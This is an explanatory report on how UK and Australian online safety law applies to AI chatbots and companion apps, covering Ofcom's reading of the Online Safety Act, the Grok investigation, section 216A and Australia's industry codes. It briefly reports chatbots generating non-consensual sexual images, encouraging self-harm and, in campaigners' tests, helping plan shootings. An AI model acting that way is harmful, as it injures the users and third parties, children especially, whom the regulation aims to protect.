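# Online safety regulation of AI chatbots and companion apps

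## Why chatbots are hard to fit into online safety law

Online safety law makes companies responsible for how they run internet services where people, especially children, may be harmed. Legislators wrote most of it with social media, forums and search engines in mind. On these services, the company supplies the software, but nearly all the content comes from users or the wider web. Making the company liable for every post would be unworkable on a site that receives millions a day, but exempting it from responsibility would give it little reason to act. The usual compromise is a platform duty, which requires the company to assess the risks its service creates and run systems to limit them.

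The provider, meaning the person or company that the law holds responsible for the service, first assesses in writing what harmful material users could meet there, how likely that is, and which features make it worse. It then adopts measures to match, such as moderators, software that detects banned material, a complaints route or age checks. A regulator publishes or approves codes that set out detailed measures, so that providers know roughly what will satisfy it, and it can investigate and fine those that fall short. The regulator is mainly concerned with the provider's system, though one vile post that gets through may be evidence that the system is bad.

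The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Providers must protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from some lawful material, including material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The illegal content duties have applied since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). Ofcom can fine a provider, and it can ask a court to make other companies withdraw their services from the provider or block access to it. Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints, but it may use them as a sign of how well a service protects people.

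Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) can in some circumstances order a service to take down a particular item, but much of the regime regulates providers' systems. Industry bodies draft codes that eSafety registers, and eSafety also writes its own binding standards. A provider that breaches a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, as eSafety warned when it reported on the weak safeguards of four companion services.

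### What happened in 2024

The British Act passed nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT, but Rei-Anderson's *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) finds that it mostly reflects worries from before generative AI. Two events in the autumn of 2024 showed that chatbots raised different concerns. In October, news broke of a lawsuit over the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Days later, Ofcom learned that users of a chatbot platform had built "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old murdered by two other teenagers in 2023, and Molly Russell, who died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing a great deal of self-harm material on social media. A coroner concluded that this material had contributed to Molly's death.

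Molly Russell's case had been one of the main arguments for a British online safety law. Platform duties address cases like hers, in which other people made the posts she saw and the platforms' recommendation systems showed them to her. By contrast, a user created the chatbot clone of her by typing in a name and a description, and a language model wrote every line after that.

Ofcom responded on 8 November with its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Ofcom reminded providers that the Act already covered many chatbots, and urged those affected to prepare for their duties. But the letter listed situations, and whether a provider had duties depended on which of them described its service.

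Litigation has since widened to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as a companion. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI for wrongful death (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle claims by several families over teenagers' suicides.

### Five things people call a chatbot

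General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are chatbots that companies offer for many tasks, including homework, code, recipes and travel plans. They are probably what most people mean by "chatbot".

A companion app offers a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. Replika and Nomi are well-known examples, but less famous apps can also have many users. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that one provider, Novi, has nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi's age checks in January 2026.

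Some sites let users write a character's personality and a scene, then publish the character so that others can have their own conversations with it. Character.AI is the best known, and Janitor AI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI work in a similar way. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on Character.AI, notes that safeguards are harder to design because some of the content is unpredictable model output that no user uploaded.

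Social networks and messaging apps have also built chatbots into their existing products. X has Grok, Snapchat has My AI and Meta offers its assistant inside Messenger. People may use one of these without choosing to sign up for a chatbot.

The last case is the open-weight model, which is barely a service. A developer, such as Meta with Llama 4 Maverick, publishes the model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, write its interface, set its instructions and remove any safeguards that came with it, without any company necessarily seeing how they use it.

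These kinds overlap, and people don't use the products according to their labels. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety and sorted the products by how their makers marketed them. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, such as getting health advice or talking about their feelings. The figure for companion apps was 45%, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some children may not have wanted to admit to such uses and that the questions may have missed others. Only about 160 of the children had used a companion, so the gap is not strong evidence of a real difference.

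Among children who used assistants, 46% had asked for personal advice, compared with 28% of those who used companions. Companion users were more likely to chat about interests, role-play or flirt (43% against 28%). Roughly one in five of each group had talked about feelings or problems. A law that applied only to products sold as companions would therefore miss a large share of the conversations that worry regulators. Extending it to every chatbot would include those conversations, but also a great deal of homework help.

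### How many people use them

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that 81% of children and 64% of adults had used chatbots in the previous six months. Accounts differ on the children's ages. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% for 11- to 17-year-olds, while Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives it for all the internet users in a sample aged 8 to 17. Among children who use chatbots, more than a third do so daily, 53% reported using them for schoolwork, and 9% reported using them for company or someone to talk to.

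In Australia, eSafety reports that 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had ever used a companion, which it estimates is about 200,000 children nationally. Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used one. Herbert and colleagues, who ran the survey, recruited the children through an online panel rather than by random sampling, so the national estimate is approximate. They ran it in February and early March 2026, just before new Australian codes on age-restricted material took effect for AI services.

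The British 9% and the Australian half can't be compared directly because the two regulators counted different things. Ofcom counted use of chatbots for company or someone to talk to, while the Australian total includes a child who once asked ChatGPT about a sore knee. Neither figure measures harm. A separate question in the Australian survey comes closer, with 6% of users saying that a chatbot had given them harmful advice.

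Adults use chatbots this way too. Peart and colleagues cite a poll of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of these users had turned to a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app. A fifth said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide. These are self-reports, with the usual limitations, but they suggest that a regulator who blocked these conversations would also do some harm.

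### Nobody wrote the text

Platform duties suit services where one person posts, another reads, and a company carries the post between them. A private chat with an assistant involves only the user and the company, whose software generates the replies.

The UK Online Safety Act has provisions on bots. *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, points to a clause that counts a bot as a "user" if it interacts with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it. This covers a spam account on a social network but not a company's own chatbot, which the company controls. Another clause, discussed in Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, attributes to users whatever they generate or share with an automated tool. Someone who makes a fake image with a chatbot and posts it is therefore treated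 the same as someone who drew it by hand.

The Act works reasonably well when a person takes responsibility for a chatbot's output and shares it, but poorly when only the user who prompted a reply sees it. User-made characters fall between these cases because the model's answer is shaped partly by the person who wrote the character, partly by the person asking, and mostly by the company that runs the model. Many criminal speech offences also depend on the speaker's intent, and it is hard to say whose intent would count.

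Social networks moderate content by finding an item and removing it so that nobody else sees it. A chatbot generates each reply when prompted, and the next person to ask a similar question will get different wording, so deleting the first reply protects almost nobody. Useful measures have to act earlier, on how the provider trains, instructs and filters the model, and codes written for moderators contain little guidance on this.

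### The conversation is private

Much of the concern behind platform duties is about how content spreads. The British Act requires providers to consider, when they assess risk, how easily, quickly and widely content may spread through the service. Rei-Anderson argues that the whole Act is designed around limiting this spread, and that calling the chatbot problem a "loophole" understates it. In his view, bringing chatbot providers into the Act might achieve little, because nothing spreads in a one-to-one chat. That may be too pessimistic, since Parliament can rewrite the duties as well as the list of services, but it explains why adding chatbots to the list would not be enough.

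On a forum, some of the users who see a dangerous post will report it. Chatbot conversations are also private, so the only user who could report anything is the one at risk, who may be twelve and may see nothing wrong. Herbert and colleagues found that 52% of children who had used these tools did not know whether they had a reporting option. Fewer than half of parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it, so parents are not a reliable safeguard either. The provider can detect trouble only by monitoring conversations, and Rei-Anderson warns that a duty to do so could compromise users' privacy.

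Harm in a long conversation may also not be visible in any single message. Peart and colleagues worked with mental health support workers to write conversations in which a user mentions five signs of distress while asking for help with everyday tasks. Each sign was meant to fall short of a crisis but to be worrying alongside the others. Most of the models they tested did far worse when the signs were scattered through the chat than when they appeared together in one message. The offence of coercive control in England and Wales addresses a similar problem in human relationships. It exists because no one incident may look serious, and it requires repeated or continuous behaviour.

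Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (2027, in press) that some vulnerabilities emerge through the relationship with the chatbot, so no one could fully specify them beforehand. If they are right, a risk assessment that asks which groups of users are vulnerable at sign-up will miss people who become vulnerable later.

### One model can be a product, a feature or a download

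Online safety laws attach duties to services, and an AI model is not itself a service. The same model can run in a standalone app, in a social network feature or on a personal laptop.

By early 2026, people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent and images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom continued investigating X, the social network where users could share such images, but decided in February not to investigate xAI, the company behind the standalone Grok app, over the same kind of material. Rei-Anderson attributes the difference to the Act's definitions, which cover a social network much more readily than an app in which one person talks to one model. xAI still faced questions about its age checks, since separate rules apply to services that can generate pornography. Ofcom had already said in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that it could act only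 within the powers Parliament had given it. Ministers have since obtained powers to amend the Act through secondary legislation, and Stephenson Harwood expects them to use these to cover more AI-generated material (*AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*).

Downloadable models are even harder to regulate. If the duty falls on whoever runs the service, then a person who runs a model at home for his own use is both provider and user, and there is nobody else to regulate. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a similar case, an AI agent that the paper's first author built and deployed for himself, and places it outside existing regulatory frameworks. The alternative is to put the duty on the developer that released the model or the site that hosts the files. Rei-Anderson doubts that a host such as Hugging Face, which offers model files for download, could assess the risks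 of its models if it had to question each one individually, and he worries that trying to do so would hamper open-source development.

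## Which chatbots the UK Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act has no category for chatbots. It regulates three kinds of internet service, and a chatbot's provider has duties only if the service offering the chatbot fits at least one of them. The model's capability and users' attachment to it do not affect whether the service is covered.

### The statutory tests

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows this sharing, even if nobody has ever used it and however little of the content comes from users. A company that adds a small public gallery to a private image app therefore turns the app into a user-to-user service.

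A search service is an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. Taylor Wessing summarise the definition of a search engine as a service or function that lets people search more than one website or database. A shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue would therefore not be a search service. Read literally, the definition would cover a homework helper that queries two textbook databases, though few people would call it a search engine. A service that has a search engine and also lets users share content usually counts as a user-to-user service.

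The remaining test is whether the provider itself publishes or displays pornography. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* includes material that a provider publishes through software or an algorithm, so an image counts even if no employee chose it. Pornography here means content that can reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. A provider that publishes it must use highly effective age checks to keep children from accessing it.

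A service that fits more than one category must meet the duties of each, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*. The Act covers only services that have a link with the United Kingdom, and it exempts a few kinds, such as tools that a business runs only for its own staff.

### How Ofcom reads the tests

Ofcom applied these definitions to generative AI in its open letter of November 2024. Ofcom considers a service user-to-user if people can share a chatbot's text, images or videos with other users of the service, for example in a group chat. This applies whether the chatbot is the whole service or a small part of a social network. It also counts sites where users make their own chatbots and offer them to others as user-to-user services. It classes tools that fetch live results from the web as search services, such as a chatbot that answers a health question with material from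 advice sites and patient forums. A tool that can generate pornography falls under the age-check rules.

The letter did not end the confusion. In a Commons debate a year later, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI. On 18 December 2025 Ofcom published an explainer that also described the chatbots the Act leaves out. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

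- it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself and with no other users
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies
- it cannot generate pornographic content

The Act covers a chatbot that fails any one of the conditions, but not necessarily everything it writes. In a statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the duties on illegal content and children's safety cover AI output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. A private exchange that involves neither is outside those duties, even if the service has them for other content. This is easy to miss when a company or minister says a chatbot is "in scope".

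All of this is Ofcom's interpretation, and a court could read the definitions differently.

### The tests applied to particular products

The table shows where Ofcom's reading puts some common products, on the assumption that each has only the feature named.

| Service | Does the Act apply? | Which output the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with live web search | Yes, as a search service | Replies that draw on search results |
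| Site where users publish their own characters | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Everything the published characters produce |
| Chatbot with group chat | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Replies that other members of the group may see |
| Companion app that generates sexual images | Yes, as a publisher of pornography | The pornographic images, through age checks |
| Companion app that writes sexual text only | No | None |
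| Standalone chatbot, including an assistant sold without web search | No | None |

Many assistants let the user switch web search off. Doing so for one question does not take the service out of the Act, because a search service is one that includes a search engine, but it does affect whether the provider's duties apply to the reply. If a teenager asks about ways to hurt herself and the assistant summarises a forum page it has found, the summary is probably search content and the duties apply. But if the assistant writes much the same thing from what the model learned in training, there is no search result and the duties do not apply, though the teenager may see no difference. Ofcom's letter and explainer give no rule for replies that mix both sources, which assistants with search can easily produce.

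When a user prompts a chatbot in a group chat, its replies count as user-generated content under the clause on automated tools in section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, because the rest of the group may see them. If the bot joins in unprompted, no user has applied the tool to anything, so a provider could argue that the message is not user-generated content.

Some chatbots let a user create a link that opens a conversation for somebody else. Ofcom's letter does not mention links, but the wording of section 3 seems to cover them, so the provider of an otherwise private chatbot could acquire duties by adding this feature. The duties would cover only the conversations that other people can open. Pasting a reply into a WhatsApp message is different, because the recipient encounters it through WhatsApp rather than the chatbot.

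Ofcom's boldest claim in its letter is that any text, image or video created by a user-made chatbot character is user-generated content. The reasoning appears to be that the character's author applied the tool and the person chatting is another user who encounters the result. On this reading, the Act's duties cover private one-to-one conversations, which they otherwise rarely do.

A provider could reply that the character's author typed only a name and a description, and that a model under the provider's control produced the words. If a court agreed, the site would still be a user-to-user service, because users publish characters on it, but its duties might cover only the descriptions and pictures that users upload. Even on Ofcom's reading, a character that its author keeps private is not covered, because no other user can encounter it. And if a company's own staff write all the characters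 on an app, the company would have no duty over the same conversations, because no user created the characters.

Sexual content brings a companion app into the Act only in a limited way. According to Ofcom's letter, the pornography duties concern images, video and audio. An app that sends explicit pictures must check its users' ages, while an app that only writes explicit messages need not, unless another feature brings it into the Act. The duty is only to keep children away from pornography. If an app that sends explicit pictures has no search or sharing features, its provider breaches no duty under the Act when the app encourages an adult user to harm himself.

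### Why the same model can be in or out

The same model may be used in all of these cases. The Act's duties cover material that reaches a person from another user, through a search engine, or as pornography that the provider publishes. Text that a model writes for the person who asked for it fits none of these categories.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* does address content that companies publish using software. Section 55 counts the output of an automated tool that the provider makes available as "provider content", and section 226 treats whoever makes a generating tool available as having control of what it generates. But these rules serve narrow purposes, such as exempting readers' comments on provider content and identifying the provider. Apart from its rules on pornography, the Act imposes no safety duties on provider content. This seems sensible for a newspaper's or shop's website, where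 the publisher chose the words and other law already applies to them, but less so for a company whose software writes millions of replies that no employee has read.

The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, described the Act's treatment of chatbots as uneven, a conclusion the government had reached after work with Ofcom.

### The Grok investigation

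On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, the provider of X, over sexual images that people were making with Grok. Ofcom said it had contacted X about the images on 5 January and received a response from xAI on 9 January. Ofcom wanted to know whether the company had properly assessed the risk of such images spreading on its network, taken them down quickly, and protected children from pornography.

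Ofcom also considered investigating xAI as the provider of the standalone Grok service, but confirmed in a statement on 3 February that it could not do so over the creation of illegal images. The Act covered Grok's images when they were shared on X, because users share content there. For the standalone service, the Act covered at most children's access to pornography.

Ofcom had ruled out one ground for investigating xAI but was still examining whether to investigate its age checks, so Digital Policy Alert (2026) goes a little too far in recording that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction. The remaining ground was a poor match for the complaint, because an age check does not stop an adult from digitally undressing a colleague in a photograph.

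Other laws filled part of the gap. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok. Creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one to be created, also became an offence on 6 February. A person who asked standalone Grok for such an image could then be committing a crime, but the company that fulfilled the request had no duty under the Online Safety Act to prevent it.

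Ofcom next ran what it called a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, planned for February and March, in which its researchers used Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that by 14 October Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography behind X's age gate. Ofcom did not think this fault was directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once.

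Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including reports and complaints about that content. It made no finding on X's duties to protect children and reserved the right to return to them. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, but it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

### Section 216A

In February 2026 the UK government promised to close what it called a legal loophole and make all AI chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. It used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before the House of Lords and became law on 29 April, as Osborne Clarke report. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 216A to the Online Safety Act, and it took effect the same day.

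Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, which ministers draft and Parliament approves without the full procedure for a bill. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power. The section itself puts no duty on any provider. Ministers may use the power only to minimise or mitigate the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. These are the offences that the Act treats most strictly, and they include child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse.

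An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, whatever proportion of its content comes from AI. The definition covers companion apps and assistants, as well as photo editors with a "generate" button and search engines that put AI summaries above their results. Ministers may make regulations that set different rules for different kinds of service, or for one tool within a service, and may exempt some kinds of provider.

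Ministers may apply the existing illegal content duties of user-to-user and search services to the services they select, or write similar ones. These duties may cover every kind of illegal content, even where the existing equivalent covers only priority illegal content. Ministers may also require providers to report child sexual abuse content, and give Ofcom powers to demand information, issue codes and impose fines. They may amend any definition in the Act except the section on the meaning of "harm". They could therefore redefine "user-to-user service", or change the clause on when a bot is a user, instead of adding a category for AI.

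The power covers only illegal content, which has large consequences for self-harm. The list of duties that ministers may copy omits sections 11 and 12 of the Online Safety Act, which require providers to protect children from lawful but harmful material. If a standalone chatbot praises a 13-year-old for skipping meals and its words do not amount to an offence, regulations under section 216A could not require the provider to stop it just because it is harmful. Stephenson Harwood also describes the new Act's online safety measures as notably limited to illegal conduct. The reference to facilitating offences widens the power somewhat, so ministers could impose duties about a chatbot that helps an adult write messages to groom a child, even if no single reply was illegal.

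The consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, invites views on what the rules should require and which services they should cover, from chatbots to image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The government intends to lay regulations before Parliament later in 2027.

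Section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act also requires ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations before then. The government's timetable puts the draft regulations after that date, so ministers will have to report. In the meantime, standalone chatbots remain outside the Online Safety Act. The government has also softened its language. In February it said it would bind all chatbot providers, but in December it proposed to bring "more" chatbots under the Act.

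### The separate power over children's access

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which passed at about the same time, gives ministers another power, to restrict children's access to online services. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* says the power, as proposed, extended to any legislation on such restrictions, so ministers would not have to work through the Online Safety Act. Section 216A concerns what an AI service produces or helps people of any age do, and requires a connection with crime, whereas the children's power concerns who may use a service, even if its content is entirely lawful.

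The government planned to use the children's power quickly. CMS noted in the spring that a consultation would close on 26 May and that ministers had promised a response by the summer. On 8 September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons about the government's next steps to protect children online (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). By November the government was preparing a ban on social media for under-16s.

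The ban, as ministers have described it, would do little about chatbots. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a post on his internet law blog, Smith (2026) quotes a minister who told MPs that the ban would capture user-to-user platforms "whose purpose is to enable online interaction", where users can post material and there is an algorithm. A standalone chatbot is not a user-to-user platform. A site with user-made characters lets people post, but its provider could say that its purpose is conversation with software. The ban's scope was still unsettled in the autumn, as the Culture Secretary has suggested that it might extend to online marketplaces with messaging. If the scope stays close to the minister's description, a 14-year-old could lose access to Instagram but still be able to use a companion app.

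### The chatbot offence that did not become law

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, wanted to use criminal law instead. On 2 March 2026 she proposed requiring any provider of an online service, including a large language model, to assess the risk that people would use it to make child sexual abuse images. A provider already regulated by the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report a risk to Ofcom, according to the text in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. The Lords rejected the proposal by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament.

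On 18 March she returned with a broader set of amendments, and this time she won. As moved, one of them would have made it an offence to create or supply an AI chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threatens national security, or encourages activity that threatens public safety (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot without first assessing those risks, or to release one without acting on a risk already found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

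For users under 18, the amendments would also have covered content harmful to children as the Online Safety Act defines it, including material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Section 216A leaves out this lawful material. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendments, said they would also outlaw coercive design and make senior executives personally liable, according to Parallel Parliament.

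Law firms have since published conflicting accounts of what happened to these offences. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Act created an offence of developing or making available a chatbot that generates prohibited content, and Wiggin gives much the same account. In June, RPC treated the amendments as still due to go to the Commons.

The Crime and Policing Act contains offences aimed at tools that make sexual images, but no general offence of supplying a dangerous chatbot. When the Commons debated the amendments proposing that offence on 14 April, the government opposed them and offered a progress report instead. On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to the division record in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Act's provisions on chatbots are section 248, which contains the power,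 and section 249, which provides for the progress report. Section 250 makes a company liable for crimes that its senior managers commit, but it does not make managers liable for what a chatbot writes.

### The arguments over the government's route

Supporters of the offences wanted companies to test a chatbot before selling it, as makers of other dangerous products must. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage told the Commons that the government's approach was like waiting for an aircraft to crash before thinking about its safety features. She also argued that the harm lies partly in addictive and manipulative design, which a rule about illegal content would miss. Kidron cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots were willing to help plan shootings in the United States. She also said that when a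 chatbot entraps a child, the police have nobody to pursue because they do not regard it as a person.

The Home Office minister Sarah Jones replied that regulation was a more effective and proportionate tool than criminal law, and that it would apply to companies abroad. She added that the Lords amendments would not have covered some image generators and AI toys. She was probably right about image generators, because Kidron's definition of a chatbot required a system that mimics a human or human conversation. But a talking toy seems to fit that definition.

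A better argument against the offences is their breadth. Under the wording Kidron moved in March, a company would have committed a crime by supplying a chatbot that "produces" the listed content. The wording did not mention how often the chatbot did so, or what the company knew or had tried to prevent. Users can get almost any general-purpose model to write something that encourages a threat to public safety. Kidron offered to refine the text, and courts or prosecutors might have softened it, but providers would have had little idea what was illegal. The offence of releasing a chatbot without assessing its risks was much clearer, and would have introduced product testing without making each bad answer a potential crime.

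Kidron objected that the ministers' power covers only illegal harms. She also objected that it leaves "one person in one department" free to change an Act that Parliament had debated for years. Officials had told her that they drafted the scope as widely as possible and meant to narrow it later, and that they could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the UK government defends the power to set duties for chatbots by regulation. It argues that the technology changes quickly, that chatbots need their own duties, and that it could not write those duties into the bill before consulting and gathering evidence. Ministers may use the power only for its stated purposes, and the duties would resemble those already in the Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

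This is a reasonable answer to Kidron's overstated charge that Parliament has no oversight. It is weaker on the quality of that oversight, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations. A peer who thought the rules exempted too many companion apps would have to choose between flawed rules and none. The power is limited in purpose, but it allows changes to nearly every definition in the Act, which is more than the government needs to bring in one type of service.

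Kidron also objected in April that the regulations would not extend to enforcement or redress, according to Parallel Parliament. She was wrong on enforcement, since section 216A allows ministers to give Ofcom its full enforcement powers over AI services, including fines. She had a point on redress, because although ministers can require a provider to run a complaints procedure, the section gives parents no one to turn to if the provider ignores their complaint, and Ofcom does not resolve individual cases.

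The government's route is also likely to be slow. Ofcom told a Lords committee, in evidence Smith quotes, that its obligations to consult, gather evidence and hear from companies limit how fast it can move. Smith thinks this is unavoidable when Parliament leaves so much to a regulator. The Online Safety Act's first duties on illegal content took effect almost 17 months after the Act became law, and Woodhouse does not expect full implementation until mid-2027. If Parliament approves the chatbot regulations during 2027 and Ofcom then has to consult on guidance or a code, providers of standalone chatbots may not face an enforceable duty until 2028.

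## How Australia classifies chatbots

Australia already regulates many of the standalone chatbots that the British government is still consulting about. Australia's rules depend mainly on what a chatbot can produce and whether a child could access it. Web search and sharing features, which decide most cases in the UK, matter much less. The current rules are industry codes. A broader law that the Australian Parliament passed in November 2026 will replace them in about a year.

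### How a code is made

In July 2024 eSafety directed the online industry to develop stronger protections for children. Industry associations drafted the codes, consulted the public and discussed the drafts with eSafety. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* explains that the Commissioner can register a code only if she is satisfied that it creates "appropriate community safeguards". Once she has registered it, the services it covers must follow it, and eSafety can direct a company that does not to comply.

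The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argues that the public can trust the codes to contain measures that industry itself considers proportionate and feasible. This also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it cannot comply. But companies that draft their own rules have an interest in keeping them modest, and a code can meet the registration test without including the strongest safeguards available. eSafety has said it will monitor whether companies can deliver the protections they set for themselves.

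eSafety registered three codes in June 2025, for search engines, internet service providers and hosting services, and they took effect on 27 December. It registered six more later that year, which took effect on 9 March 2026. Between them, the six cover app stores, gaming services, pornography sites, social media, messaging, equipment makers and generative AI services, including companion chatbots. Some duties to check ages started later still, on 27 June 2026 for search engines and 9 September for app stores.

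### Unlawful material and age-restricted material

Chatbot providers in Australia face two sets of rules. The older Unlawful Material Codes and Standards cover the worst content, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. The nine newer Age-Restricted Material Codes focus on what Inman Grant calls "lawful but awful" material. eSafety's factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes* lists pornography, high-impact violence, and material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Australia's National Classification Scheme reserves this material for adults, with a rating of R18+ or X18+.

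Checking every user's age addresses only one of the two sets of codes. If a companion app writes explicit scenes between adults, its provider can meet the newer codes by confirming that the user is 18 or older. An age check does not help if the app can produce child abuse material, because the law forbids that material to adults too.

The newer codes focus on images and videos but also apply to what chatbots write. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, they are meant to stop chatbots having conversations with minors that are sexually explicit or encourage self-harm or suicide. This differs greatly from the British pornography duties, which Ofcom reads as excluding text.

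### When a chatbot needs an age check

The codes place the strongest obligations on the highest-risk services. For chatbots, the most important distinction is whether the provider must check users' ages. According to the factsheet, this duty covers chatbots and generative AI services that can generate age-restricted material "without appropriate safeguards". The duty applies whether the company markets its product as a friend or as an office assistant.

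Whether a chatbot needs an age check depends mostly on its safeguards, because almost any large language model can write something explicit or dangerous if a user pushes it hard enough. A test based on capability alone would cover nearly every chatbot. A provider has to consider the model together with its training, instructions and filters, and assess what a child could get from the finished product.

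eSafety's announcement of the March codes words the rule for companion chatbots a little differently. Companions that can generate sexually explicit, high-impact violence or self-harm material must confirm that a person is an adult before giving access to that material. The announcement does not mention safeguards, so a provider might think that companions face a stricter test. The two versions are probably compatible, because a companion that reliably blocks such material has nothing to put behind an age check.

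It is less clear how reliable the safeguards must be. eSafety says it targets systemic failures rather than individual incidents. A provider is probably not in breach if a teenager extracts one explicit paragraph after an hour of trying, but it has a systemic problem if the chatbot produces the same paragraph for anyone who asks twice. Many products will fall between these cases, and their providers must make a judgement that eSafety may investigate and disagree with.

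eSafety put these judgements near the top of its work. Its first priorities for 2026 under the new codes included chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful material. Inman Grant had earlier cited anecdotal reports of children as young as ten spending up to five hours a day with AI companions, at times in sexual conversations. Such reports can't show how common the problem is, but they explain why a regulator would start there.

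### A companion app, step by step

A hypothetical companion app has characters that flirt with the user and write explicit scenes on request. It has no web search, and users cannot share their conversations.

The provider first considers what the app can generate. Explicit scenes are age-restricted material, and the app offers them as a feature, so no safeguard keeps them from children. The provider must therefore confirm that a user is an adult, either at login or only when the user tries to access or generate the restricted material.

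The second option lets a 15-year-old keep using the app for ordinary conversation. But the provider then has to recognise when flirting becomes sexually explicit, which may be unclear in a long role-play. A provider that doubts it can detect the change would be safer checking every user's age at login.

Next, the provider chooses a method of checking users' ages. The codes do not prescribe one or require government identity documents, but eSafety expects the method to be accurate, robust, fair and reliable. The method must also comply with privacy law, and the provider must consider whether its effect on users' privacy is proportionate to the safety aim. Clicking a button that says "I am 18 years or older" is no longer enough on a pornography site, and it is unlikely to count as robust on this app.

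If the app is rated 18+, the app store also has to take steps to stop children from downloading it. These steps don't affect a child who reaches the same service through a web browser.

If the provider removes the explicit scenes, blocks violent and self-harm material, and its filters work, it no longer needs to check ages under these codes. The codes cover only particular kinds of material, which do not include expressions of affection, so the characters may still tell a ten-year-old every evening that they love her and miss her when she is at school.

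### A general assistant, step by step

The model behind an assistant sold for homework, recipes and office work has probably also learned from erotic fiction and descriptions of self-harm, so it can produce both. The company has trained it to refuse such requests and has added filters. If those count as appropriate safeguards, the company does not have to check users' ages, and a 13-year-old can use the assistant.

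The company has to reassess the classification as the assistant changes. If a new version starts giving extreme dieting instructions to anyone who claims to be writing a novel, its safeguards may no longer be appropriate. If so, the assistant would need age checks, even though its name, purpose and marketing had not changed.

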